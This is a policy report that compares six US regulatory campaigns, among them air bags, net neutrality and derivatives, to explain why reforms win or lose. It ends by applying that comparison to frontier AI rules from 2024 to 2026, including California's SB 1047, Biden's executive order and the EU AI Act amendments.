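The 1966 act required car safety standards and let courts review their removal, which gave reformers something to enforce. The Federal Trade Commission had no duty to write privacy rules in 2000, so nobody could have sued it for failing to write any. But the act protected the air bag rule only as long as Congress left the rule alone, and the House had shown in 1979 that it was willing to interfere. When Congress stopped Brooksley Born's inquiry by statute in 1998, a court could not have helped her.

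Reformers disagreed about air bags and belts but agreed that car makers should have to protect people who did not buckle up. None of their leading experts abandoned that position, unlike the biologists who turned against a recombinant DNA law.

### Predictions, and children killed by air bags

The reformers' estimates were much too high. In 1977 NHTSA predicted that air bags alone would save 9,000 lives a year. Kahane puts the number for 2012, when nearly every car had them, at 2,930, and NHTSA's official figure is 2,213. The early forecasts assumed that because air bags protected dummies in 35 mph test crashes, they would prevent almost every death in real frontal crashes up to that speed. By 1984 NHTSA's analysts had found that about three-quarters of deaths among unbelted people in front seats involved something an air bag could not help with, such as being thrown from the car or hit from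 the side.

Air bags also killed people, because early ones could burst out at 200 mph and endanger anyone sitting close. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2008) lists 284 confirmed deaths, including 180 children, 28 of them infants in rear-facing seats. Most of the other children were unbelted or wore their belts wrongly. Over the same period, air bags saved an estimated 25,782 lives, or about 90 for each person they killed.

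The ratio was much worse for passengers at first. In late 1996 NHTSA estimated that air bags had saved 164 front-seat passengers, and it later counted 39 children killed by air bags by the end of that year. Leonard Evans, a former General Motors safety researcher, argues on his website, Science Serving Society, that this was foreseeable. Engineers had worried about children since the late 1960s and published a paper on the danger in 1972. Evans also shows a photograph of Nader demonstrating an air bag simulator on an unbelted three-year-old in 1977.

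The federal test was partly responsible. Air bags had to protect an unbelted adult dummy in a 30 mph crash into a solid barrier, which encouraged companies to make them powerful. The test was reasonable when few people wore belts, but much less so by the mid-1990s, when most did. In 1997 NHTSA allowed a gentler test, and companies weakened the bags. A later NHTSA evaluation found that children in the front seat had a 45 percent lower risk of death in frontal crashes with the weaker bags than with the original ones. Better-designed bags became mandatory by the 2007 model year. Defective inflators made by the Japanese company Takata have since killed 23 people in the United States.

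Car makers had a good case when they said that seat belts mattered more than air bags. In frontal crashes, a belt alone cuts the risk of death by 50 percent, an air bag alone by 34 percent, and the two together by 61 percent, according to Mueller's *Airbags*, a guide from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. If Americans had worn belts in 1977 as often as they do now, the argument for air bags would have been much weaker, though still strong enough to justify them.

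NHTSA credits frontal air bags with saving more than 50,000 lives over 30 years. Mueller cites a higher NHTSA estimate of 70,059 through 2019. That estimate is higher at least partly because it also counts people whom air bags would have saved in crashes that newer safety features now prevent or make survivable. By either estimate, air bags have saved far more people than they have killed.

### Geier and the price of flexibility

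Dole's compromise later made it harder for some injured people to sue. Alexis Geier was wearing her seat belts in 1992 when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree. The car had no air bag, and she sued Honda for not installing one.

The 1966 act barred states from setting car safety standards that differed from the federal ones, but it also provided that meeting a federal standard did not exempt a company from liability under common law, the law judges make through cases. In 2000 the Supreme Court still ruled against Geier, five to four. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that a state duty to install air bags would have undercut both Dole's gradual phase-in and the choice of devices.

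Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, replied that the act defined a federal standard as a minimum. He argued that nothing in Dole's rule limited how many air bags a company could install, and that the extra credit showed she wanted more of them. Breyer answered that she had no need to set a limit, because the real danger was that companies would install too few. The ruling overrode decisions by the highest courts of New York, Ohio, Arizona, Indiana and New Hampshire, which had allowed suits like Geier's.

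## Which features went with losing across the six cases

Of the six rules or proposed rules, only the air bag requirement held. The table's column on online speech covers both losing groups, campaigners against indecency and victims of anonymous libel.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1973–86 | Online speech, 1995–98 | Online privacy, 1997–2003 | Derivatives, 1992–2010 | Net neutrality, 2005–25 | Air bags, 1977–91 |
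|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Split among reformers** | Many scientists came to oppose any new law | Family groups disagreed about exempting access providers | Over state laws, and over whether to legislate yet | No coalition until after 2008 | Mostly united | Over devices, not over having a rule |
| **Dominant argument** | Freedom of research | Free speech, growth, parental control | Let a young industry regulate itself | Legal certainty for a huge market | Fairness in public, FCC authority in court | Lives saved against cost |
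| **Visible harm** | None | Before, but few noticed | No single disaster | Some before, most after | Small, before and after | Large, before, every year |
| **Business** | Universities led the opposition | Online services gained; copyright owners got their own rule | Nearly united against | Dealers against; exchanges wanted looser rules too | Providers against; websites in favor, then less interested | Car makers against; insurers in favor |
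| **Trusted experts** | Biologists who had changed their minds | None in particular | A divided FTC | Treasury and Federal Reserve | FCC majority of the day, then judges | The safety agency's own analysts |
| **Where gains sat, and who undid them** | NIH guidelines; NIH | Criminal statute; Supreme Court | Company promises, a state email law; Congress | CFTC's existing powers; Congress | FCC rules; the next majority, then a court | Standard under a statute that let courts review repeal; nobody |
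| **Outcome** | Blocked, then displaced by self-regulation | Ban reversed; state libel claims overridden | Displaced; state email law overridden | Blocked, then overridden; mostly won back in 2010 | Reversed | Held |

The air bag case differed from all five defeats in three ways. Officials counted a harm that recurred every year, the regulator's own analysts made the case for the rule, and the law allowed a court to review the rule's removal. Net neutrality had the other two advantages of the air bag case, a coalition that agreed on binding rules and a rich business ally, but still lost.

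Reformers also won smaller victories within the five defeats, such as the children's privacy act, the do-not-call list, the copyright takedown rule and the 2010 derivatives law. These are useful comparisons because reformers won them from the same Congress, or on the same issue, as a campaign that failed.

### How often reformers lose anyway

Most campaigns to change federal policy fail, whoever runs them. The best evidence is Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues' *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). The researchers drew organizations at random from federal lobbying reports, with busier lobbies more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each one about that lobbyist's most recent issue. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, some famous and some obscure. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed every issue for four years. They grouped the participants into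 214 "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same result, whether or not they coordinated. That is close to this report's definition of a reform coalition.

Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 of them after four. When it did change, the change was usually significant (27 issues) rather than modest (13).

Money was a weak predictor of who won. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted 52 percent of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions 47 percent, neither distinguishable from chance. This was partly because rich groups provoke rich opponents, and partly because most sides had both rich and poor members. One side had a large advantage in resources on only 19 issues, and there money seemed to help more in blocking change than in winning it. Defenders of existing policy who had that advantage won on six of seven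 issues, while policy changed on only five of the twelve where the richer side wanted change.

Business lobbying may still do harm. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying, and some groups may have more influence than you'd expect from their budgets. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) compares the result with work by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of a small top tier of interest groups influence which policies the government adopts. Both findings can be true if the two sides' total spending cancels out while a few entrenched groups keep their access.

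The position of the president's administration mattered much more than money. The administration actively pushed for change on 12 issues, and significant change followed within two years on seven of them. It actively defended existing policy on 18, and significant change followed on one. The derivatives case fits this pattern, since the Treasury opposed Brooksley Born and prevailed. Net neutrality fits until 2024, because the rules were adopted and repealed as the president's party changed. But the Carter administration sponsored the recombinant DNA bill, Clinton's Justice Department opposed Exon's indecency ban in 1995, and the Reagan administration repealed the air bag rule. All three administrations lost, the first two in Congress and the third in court.

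The advantage of existing policy explains only some of the defeats. It fits recombinant DNA and general online privacy, where reformers wanted a statute and Congress did nothing. But in other cases the reformers' opponents changed the law, by granting immunity in 1996, exempting swaps in 2000 and repealing the FCC's rules in 2017. The air bag rule became existing policy in 1977, and when the Supreme Court required the agency to justify removing it, the rule gained some of the protection that usually helps opponents of regulation.

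### Splits and defections

The classic evidence on internal conflict is William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), a study of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. Gamson counted a group as successful if its opponents accepted it as a legitimate representative or if the people it spoke for gained new advantages (Giugni 1998, *Was It Worth the Effort?*). Successful groups tended to be centralized and to have a single demand and no factions. Gamson concluded that factionalism deserved its "sorry reputation".

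Gamson published the data, so other scholars could check the result. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, used more advanced statistics and found that alliances helped, and that groups trying to replace or destroy an established group usually failed. The absence of factions ranked third among their predictors, behind these two. Jack Goldstone's 1980 reanalysis challenged the result more seriously. After correcting what he saw as errors in method, he found that a group's organization and tactics had no effect on whether it succeeded, and that broad national crises mattered far more. According to Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, a third team tested three versions of the data in 1992, including one with Goldstone's corrections, and still found that factionalism made groups less likely to win new advantages.

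The finding on factions has held up better than Goldstone's critique alone would suggest, but it covers only one kind of split. Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019) note in *Infighting and Insurrection* that Gamson measured only formal schism, when part of a group breaks away. Activists often argue without breaking up, and the arguments can help them settle on a strategy or divide the work. Early studies never tested whether departures do more harm than disputes. Also, a large share of Gamson's groups were trade unions, which often want recognition from an employer more than a law.

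The six cases suggest that it matters most who leaves a reform movement and what the movement loses as a result. The air bag reformers lost nothing essential by quarreling over devices. When the biologists who had raised the alarm about recombinant DNA turned against a law to regulate it, the campaign for the law lost its evidence. The net neutrality campaign lost a powerful ally when Google compromised with Verizon in 2010, but it kept all its arguments.

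A defection can also be a sign that a movement's argument is weak. The biologists left largely because new evidence reassured them, and that evidence would have made the bill harder to pass even if they had all kept quiet. One case is not enough to separate the effect of their leaving from the effect of the evidence.

Reformers are probably more prone to division than their opponents because they can propose many different changes, while their opponents have only the existing policy to defend. On 22 of the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, rival groups wanted different changes and worked against each other, while defenders almost always formed a single side. The three competing privacy bills of 2000 are an example of such division among reformers. The net neutrality movement was mostly united and still lost, so unity seems to help but not to be enough.

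### Radical flanks

Extreme allies may also discredit moderate ones. Sociologists call the extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and for a long time they had only historical cases as evidence of its effects. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Each participant read about an activist group whose tactics and demands the researchers made either moderate or radical, and then about a second, moderate group described the same way to everyone.

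Participants who had first read about radical tactics, such as blocking traffic or dousing delivery trucks with blood, gave more support to the moderate group, which looked more reasonable by comparison. The gain was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation in each experiment, and radical demands had no such effect on support. The researchers admit that reading about the two groups one after the other may have exaggerated the contrast.

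Other studies found that radical tactics can hurt the radicals themselves. In all six experiments in *The activist's dilemma* (2020), extreme protest reduced support for the movement that used it, and in five it also reduced support for the movement's cause. In *The Radical Flank* (2024), Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found in one experiment that moderates gained from having violent allies, and in another that the main effect was to make the violent group less popular. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarized in the University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics*, concludes that the effect can go either way and is more likely to be negative when the radicals use violence.

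We can learn little about the six cases from these experiments, because the radicals in those cases had radical demands but not radical tactics. In the recombinant DNA debate, a leader of the opposition to the strict Senate bill of 1977 was willing to accept a milder one the next year. That looks like a contrast effect among lobbyists, but Congress adjourned without passing either bill. The experiments also measure public opinion, which the net neutrality campaign already had on its side.

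### Framing

Reformers usually talked about safety or fairness, and their opponents about freedom, growth or legal certainty. The argument that rules would drive business abroad came up in the derivatives case but was minor elsewhere. In the five cases where reformers lost, the winning arguments had little in common except the claim that regulators would damage something valuable that was working well. Car makers lost even though they made much the same claim about cost and public annoyance.

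The framing of an issue is also hard to change once people have settled into it. Baumgartner and colleagues found that a new framing had emerged on four of their 98 issues by the next Congress. It took over completely on only one, a minor dispute about a telephone tax. Opponents fight any attempt to redefine an issue, and lobbyists who keep changing their argument lose credibility with congressional staff.

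The researchers could not study how issues are first framed, because most of the issues they examined were already well advanced. That gap is important for new technologies, where the first framing may be the decisive one. Recombinant DNA is a partial exception to the pattern, since a safety problem became partly a dispute about freedom of research within about two years. Cox and Wyden did something easier than changing the framing, which was to attach a different remedy to Exon's.

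### The timing of harm

Visible harm before the decision did not guarantee a rule. Kenneth Zeran's ordeal came nine months before Congress passed Section 230, and Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed a month before Congress stopped the CFTC. In each case, either few people were harmed or the industry paid for the damage. When the CFTC issue returned after 2008, with taxpayers paying to rescue AIG, Congress passed a statute in less than two years. This fits Goldstone's emphasis on national crises, but the air bag rule survived without one. Road deaths were high every year, and a safety agency published the numbers.

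A shock can also draw attention away from a reform, as the September 11 attacks probably did with the general privacy bills. Lobbyists of every kind rushed to tie their proposals to national security that autumn. Baumgartner and colleagues report that road sign makers asked for more federal money, arguing that Americans would need better signs to avoid traffic jams after a terrorist attack.

Bad timing can defeat a proposal that has no organized opposition. Nearly 100 groups wanted to abolish the federal telephone tax, which dated from the Spanish-American War, and no organized group opposed them. The House passed their bill in May 2000 with two votes against. But the Senate had other priorities, the session ended, and by the next Congress the budget surplus that had made the tax cut affordable was gone. The privacy bills also lost their best economic argument when the internet boom ended.

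### Business allies

Business was rarely united across the whole economy. Baumgartner and colleagues found companies on opposing sides of most of the issues they studied. On the 16 issues where business alone faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, business won nine and lost seven. Labor unions did worse, losing nine of eleven disputes with business. United business opposition is therefore a handicap for citizen groups, but it doesn't usually decide the result.

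In most of the reform victories, reformers had an ally with money at stake. Insurers sued over air bags, film studios and other copyright owners got their takedown rule, and clearing houses and exchanges stood to gain business from the 2010 derivatives law. Facebook's endorsement helped the 2018 sex-trafficking law. The do-not-call list is the clearest exception. Its supporters had no comparable business ally, but Congress could see how many people had registered.

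The large websites that backed net neutrality lost interest as they grew, which suggests that how long an ally stays interested matters as much as its wealth. Steedly and Foley's finding that alliances help therefore applies to technology rules only when the ally loses money each year without the rule, as the car insurers did.

### Agency rules and statutes

Gains made through agencies were the easiest to lose, and they were lost quickly. The repeal of the air bag rule, Timothy Muris's decision to drop the request for a privacy law and the 2017 repeal of net neutrality all came within a year of a new president taking office. The same thing happened to a mining policy in Baumgartner and colleagues' sample. In 1997 the Interior Department's top lawyer issued an opinion that limited the amount of land that mining companies could use for processing ore. The industry won only a small exemption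 from Congress, but President Bush's appointees rescinded the policy soon after 2001.

Court review slowed deregulation but did not prevent it. It saved the air bag rule for a time but did not save net neutrality in 2019.

A statute is much harder to undo, which helps whichever side gets one passed. Section 230 has lasted thirty years with one significant amendment, and the children's privacy act has lasted nearly as long. The derivatives exemption of 2000 stayed in force until the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. Courts can also strike down a statute, as they did with Exon's ban.

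### Preemption

Preemption came up in all six cases, and the demand did not always come from the same side.

- *Regulated parties asked for it.* Harvard and two other universities lobbied for a federal law that would override local rules on recombinant DNA. Honda used the federal air bag standard to defeat an injured driver's lawsuit.
- *Government supplied it.* Congress wrote preemption into Section 230, the 2003 email law and the 2000 derivatives law. The FCC tried to bar state net neutrality rules when it repealed its own.
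- *Reformers offered it as a concession.* Ernest Hollings's strict privacy bill of 2000 would have overridden state internet privacy laws. Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH, thought that only a mild federal law overriding local rules could save his guidelines. The reformers who won Title VII in 2010 also accepted a bar on states regulating swaps as insurance.

Preemption took effect in four cases: online speech, email, swaps and air bags. The air bag rule was the only one that held, so preemption alone does not explain losing. The outcome depended on the federal rule that remained. After *Geier*, every new car still had to protect people who did not buckle up. After Section 230, a libel victim had no claim against the company hosting the post, and after 2003, Californians could no longer require marketers to ask permission before emailing them.

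The cases where preemption failed are more informative, because in all three reformers lost in Washington but still got binding rules somewhere. Congress never overrode local rules on gene splicing, and the Cambridge ordinance lasted. A court struck down the FCC's ban on state net neutrality laws, and California's law has been in force since 2021, though a federal funding condition now threatens to make it largely unenforceable. Twenty-two states have general privacy laws, which Congress has not so far overridden. Where Congress did preempt state law, as with libel claims against websites and with swaps, reformers had to wait for Congress to change its mind. It did so on swaps after ten years but has not on libel.

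This pattern has the strongest support in the comparison, partly because it takes little judgment to tell whether a state law is in force. The pattern doesn't show whether the surviving state rules are good, or whether having fifty sets of them is worth the cost.

### Limits of a six-case comparison

The cases were chosen after their outcomes were known, and five of the six are defeats. The comparison can therefore help rule out explanations, but it is weak evidence for any of them. Baumgartner and colleagues chose a random sample because most writing about lobbying relies on striking but atypical examples. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies social movements, similarly argues that a single historical case should carry little weight and that a pattern recurring across different movements and periods should carry more.

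Chance could also produce a neat pattern here. If a coin toss decided whether each of six features was present in each case, the probability that a given feature would be present for air bags and absent from all five defeats would be 1 in 64. The probability that at least one of the six would fit this pattern would be about 9 percent. Three rows of the table appear to fit it, which is more than chance would normally produce. But a match was much easier to find because the features were partly defined by looking at the cases.

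The cases are not independent either. Congress settled online speech, general privacy and derivatives between 1996 and 2002, mostly during the same economic boom, and some of the same members took part. A mood of confidence in technology and markets could explain all three outcomes. Critics raised the same objection to Gamson's 53 groups, whose outcomes sometimes depended on one another.

Several entries in the table rest on judgment. "Trusted experts" is the least reliable, because the main evidence that lawmakers trusted an expert is often that they did what the expert wanted. Whether a coalition was split depends on who counts as a member. Google in 2010, for example, could be a defector or a company that had never fully joined.

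The causes also occurred together. The air bag case combined recurring deaths, insurers, a supportive statute and a regulator with good data, and these reinforced one another. The deaths gave the insurers a reason to sue, and the statute gave them legal grounds. Comparing six cases cannot show what would have happened if one of these had been missing. All six cases are American, and the list might be different in a parliamentary system with fewer points at which opponents can block a bill.

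### Predictions for a new case

These predictions come from the patterns above, with the best supported first. Each one includes a result that would count against it.

1. If reformers fail in Washington but no federal law or rule overrides the states, at least one binding state or local rule will be in force five years later. It would count against this if every state dropped its rules voluntarily.
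2. After the first strict state or local rule passes, someone will propose overriding it at the federal level within two years, and the federal text will be weaker than the strictest state rule. A proposal that matched or exceeded the strictest state would be evidence against this.
3. A contested agency rule or executive order with no specific statute behind it will be repealed or suspended within a year after the presidency changes party. It would fail if the rule were still in force after two such changes.
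4. Congress will pass a statute over the opposition of the main regulated industry only if another industry gains from it, or if the beneficiaries are as easy to count as the people on the do-not-call list. A statute that passed without either would refute this.
5. An accident or scandal whose costs the industry absorbs will not lead to a federal statute within two years. This rests mainly on Long-Term Capital Management, and one counterexample would be enough to drop it.
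6. If most of the experts who first raised the alarm publicly oppose a bill, it will not get a floor vote in either chamber. This has only the recombinant DNA case behind it.

Predictions about new federal rules should be compared with a baseline that always predicts no change within four years. That baseline would have been right on 58 of the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, without any information about coalitions, framing or allies.

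## Frontier AI: the rules that were lost or weakened, 2024 to 2026

Congress held many hearings on frontier AI in 2023 and 2024 but passed no statute on the most capable models. Reformers got further elsewhere. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, the Commerce Department opened an AI Safety Institute, the European Union adopted its AI Act, and California's legislature passed a safety bill called SB 1047. By the middle of 2025, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, President Trump had revoked Biden's order, and the institute had a new name and mission. In 2026, the EU postponed a large part of its act.

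### What senators heard

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, held six hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) sorted about 15 hours of testimony by theme. Witnesses from technology companies kept returning to three ideas, and senators repeated them: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and America must stay ahead.

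Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At a hearing two months later, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. He also dismissed the idea of pausing AI development, comparing the industry to a gold rush. Two of that day's witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter asking for a pause.

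Leach shows that senators and executives used similar language, but not that senators learned that language from executives. Senator Cory Booker said there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, and Nvidia's chief scientist used the same image four months later. The paper also gives inconsistent witness totals, with 21 in one place and 16 in another, where ten of the 16 came from industry.

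The senators were also more willing to regulate than Leach suggests. Altman had proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published an outline for a law with licensing, an independent regulator and no Section 230 immunity for AI companies. The outline was stricter than anything California later passed, but Congress did not act on it.

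Industry's influence is easier to see in the kind of rule that later seemed reasonable. At the first hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Sixteen months later, Governor Gavin Newsom gave nearly the same reason for vetoing SB 1047. IBM may not have persuaded anyone, since the idea has its own merits and the European Commission had already built its 2021 proposal for the AI Act around it.

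### What SB 1047 would have required

In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). As passed, it covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered companies that spent more than $10 million adapting such a model. At the time, no model was known to have crossed the main threshold.

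The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that an AI committed with little human oversight. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. Developers had four main duties.

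- *Before training*, they had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy they controlled, and publish a safety protocol, with trade secrets removed.
- *Before release*, they had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
- *Every year* from 2026, they had to hire an independent auditor, and a senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance.
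- *Within 72 hours* of learning about a safety incident, they had to report it to the state attorney general.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. The bill also protected whistleblowers and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the computing threshold, but it did not require a license.

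The state Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. In August, Wiener dropped a planned regulator and the threat of perjury charges, among other concessions. The Assembly approved the new version 48 to 16, and the Senate approved it 30 to 9.

### Experts and companies on both sides

Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, supported the bill along with Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation". The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill* (2024), she argued that it would punish developers for other people's misuse, that a mandatory "kill switch" would scare people away from building on freely available models, and that university research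 would suffer.

The last two objections do not fit the final text well. The shutdown duty applied only to copies that the developer controlled, and Li conceded that academic models fell below the threshold. The objection about misuse was stronger, because a company cannot control what others do to a model that anyone can download. The bill would still have required the company to take reasonable care that modified copies did not cause critical harm. Bengio (2024) replied nine days later that the bill was a "light touch and measured first step".

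Many of the biologists in the recombinant DNA debate changed their minds. Hinton and Bengio did not, and most of the prominent researchers who opposed SB 1047 had never shared their fears. But lawmakers still faced distinguished experts who disagreed with each other, and could choose which to trust.

Reformers also disagreed about which dangers to address. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, complained in a letter to Wiener that the bill concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also objected that developers would have to rely on testing standards that did not exist yet. A week later, eight House Democrats from California made similar points in their own letter (Roll Call, 2024).

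Google, Meta and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, opposed the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called it "premature" and said it would duplicate federal efforts. OpenAI (2024) argued that national security was a federal matter, that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies competing with China, and that Biden's executive order had already made a start.

Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Anthropic (2024) had asked for amendments and got many of them, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It forecast that serious misuse of AI could come within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. It also criticized supporters for neglecting the bill's burdens until late in the process.

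So business was split, but no company stood to lose money each year without the law, the way car insurers lost money without air bags. Anthropic might have gained a little, since it already had the kind of safety policy that the bill would have required of its competitors.

Polls were a poor guide to public opinion because each side wrote its own questions. In a poll for the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored the bill, 77 percent of Californians surveyed favored requiring safety tests. The California Chamber of Commerce told its respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and found 28 percent in support. Few small startups could have spent enough on a model for the bill to cover them.

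### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected in his veto message that it regulated models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also objected that it held large models to strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not anyone was using them in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and cited the work of the federal AI Safety Institute.

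Newsom was right that size is a crude measure of danger. But the obvious remedy, also covering dangerous small models, would have made the bill stricter, which the companies opposing it did not want. The cost threshold was there largely to spare smaller developers. Newsom also agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Wiener replied, in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the governor was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and could have raised these points while there was time to change it.

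Newsom asked a group of researchers to propose new guardrails. According to Fortune (2024), Li, whose AI startup had raised $230 million, was to lead the group. The bill had passed the Assembly with 48 votes, six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and the legislature did not attempt one. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53.

### An order that one signature could undo

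Biden's order of October 30, 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defense. It required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the computing threshold SB 1047 later used, to tell the Commerce Department about the training, their protections against theft of the model, and their safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters too. The rest of the order mostly instructed federal agencies, for example to write testing guidelines and appoint chief AI officers.

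The Commerce Department began collecting reports from frontier AI developers in early 2024 and proposed a rule that September to make them quarterly, but never finished it. Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order on January 20, 2025, and three days later told officials to find and undo actions taken under it that hindered American leadership in AI. The reporting duty, probably the only binding federal requirement aimed at frontier developers, lapsed. The government's existing voluntary guidelines remained available, and agencies kept their chief AI officers.

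OpenAI had used this order as an argument against SB 1047 five months earlier. The order would have been a poor substitute even if it had stayed in force, because it required companies to report their safety tests but not to run any or to hold back a dangerous model.

### The AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The institute had no power to compel companies to act. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test new models before release, and that autumn it and its British counterpart examined models from both companies.

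The institute had no statute of its own. OpenAI endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill that would have provided one, but Congress adjourned without passing it. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In June, Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said it would no longer limit innovators, although it had never issued a binding standard. The center's new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign rules it considered burdensome to American companies.

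Much of the technical work continued. The center kept the voluntary agreements and went on testing models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological and chemical weapons. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described security flaws that the center's staff had helped them find. In a published evaluation, the center also judged models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. This work probably survived because an administration opposed to regulation could use it for national security and competition with China, and because the companies found it helpful.

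### Europe postpones rules on uses and keeps rules on models

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, including hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery. It also sets separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. The final text, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared on July 24, 2026 and took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. The first high-risk rules would otherwise have applied on August 2.

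| Duties | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

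The amendments to the EU AI Act added prohibitions as well as delays. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists the ban on intimate images among the main changes. The ban followed a scandal in early 2026, when users of xAI's chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexualized images of real people. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role.

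The EU AI Act still requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document them, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement may be limited, since the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

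The main official reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Raposo (2026), a lawyer who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. Many civil society groups objected for the opposite reason, fearing that people rejected for a job or a loan by an algorithm would go longer without protection.

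Newsom vetoed a bill that sorted models by size and asked for rules on high-risk uses instead. In Europe, the rules on high-risk uses were delayed by more than a year, while those on large models took effect on time. Rules on uses need a standard for every kind of use and affect thousands of companies, each with a reason to complain, whereas rules on the largest models affect perhaps a dozen companies, most of them American.

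The EU's reformers also had the protection of a statute, the AI Act. Changing it required a Commission proposal and the agreement of the Parliament and the member states' governments. That process took eight months and left most of the act intact. The act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

### Did advocates move too early?

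A month after Trump won the 2024 election, Anton Leicht, a researcher at the AI policy think tank KIRA, argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that people worried about frontier AI had wasted much of their first opportunity. He accepted that the risks were real, but thought the policy window that ChatGPT opened in late 2022 came before most of the dangerous capabilities existed. As a result, he argued, advocates lost credibility when their vivid warnings, especially about AI helping to make pathogens, did not soon come true, and the rules imposed immediate costs for benefits that nobody would see for years.

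Leicht also thought that advocates had taken on allies who made them look partisan. In Europe they had joined a broad civil society coalition to save the AI Act, and in California they had accepted support from groups such as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which opponents could accuse of just wanting to slow AI down. Their bills had also united the opposition, which he expected to be more effective next time. He would have put the effort into institutions like the AI Safety Institute, which could build expertise and credibility for a later opportunity.

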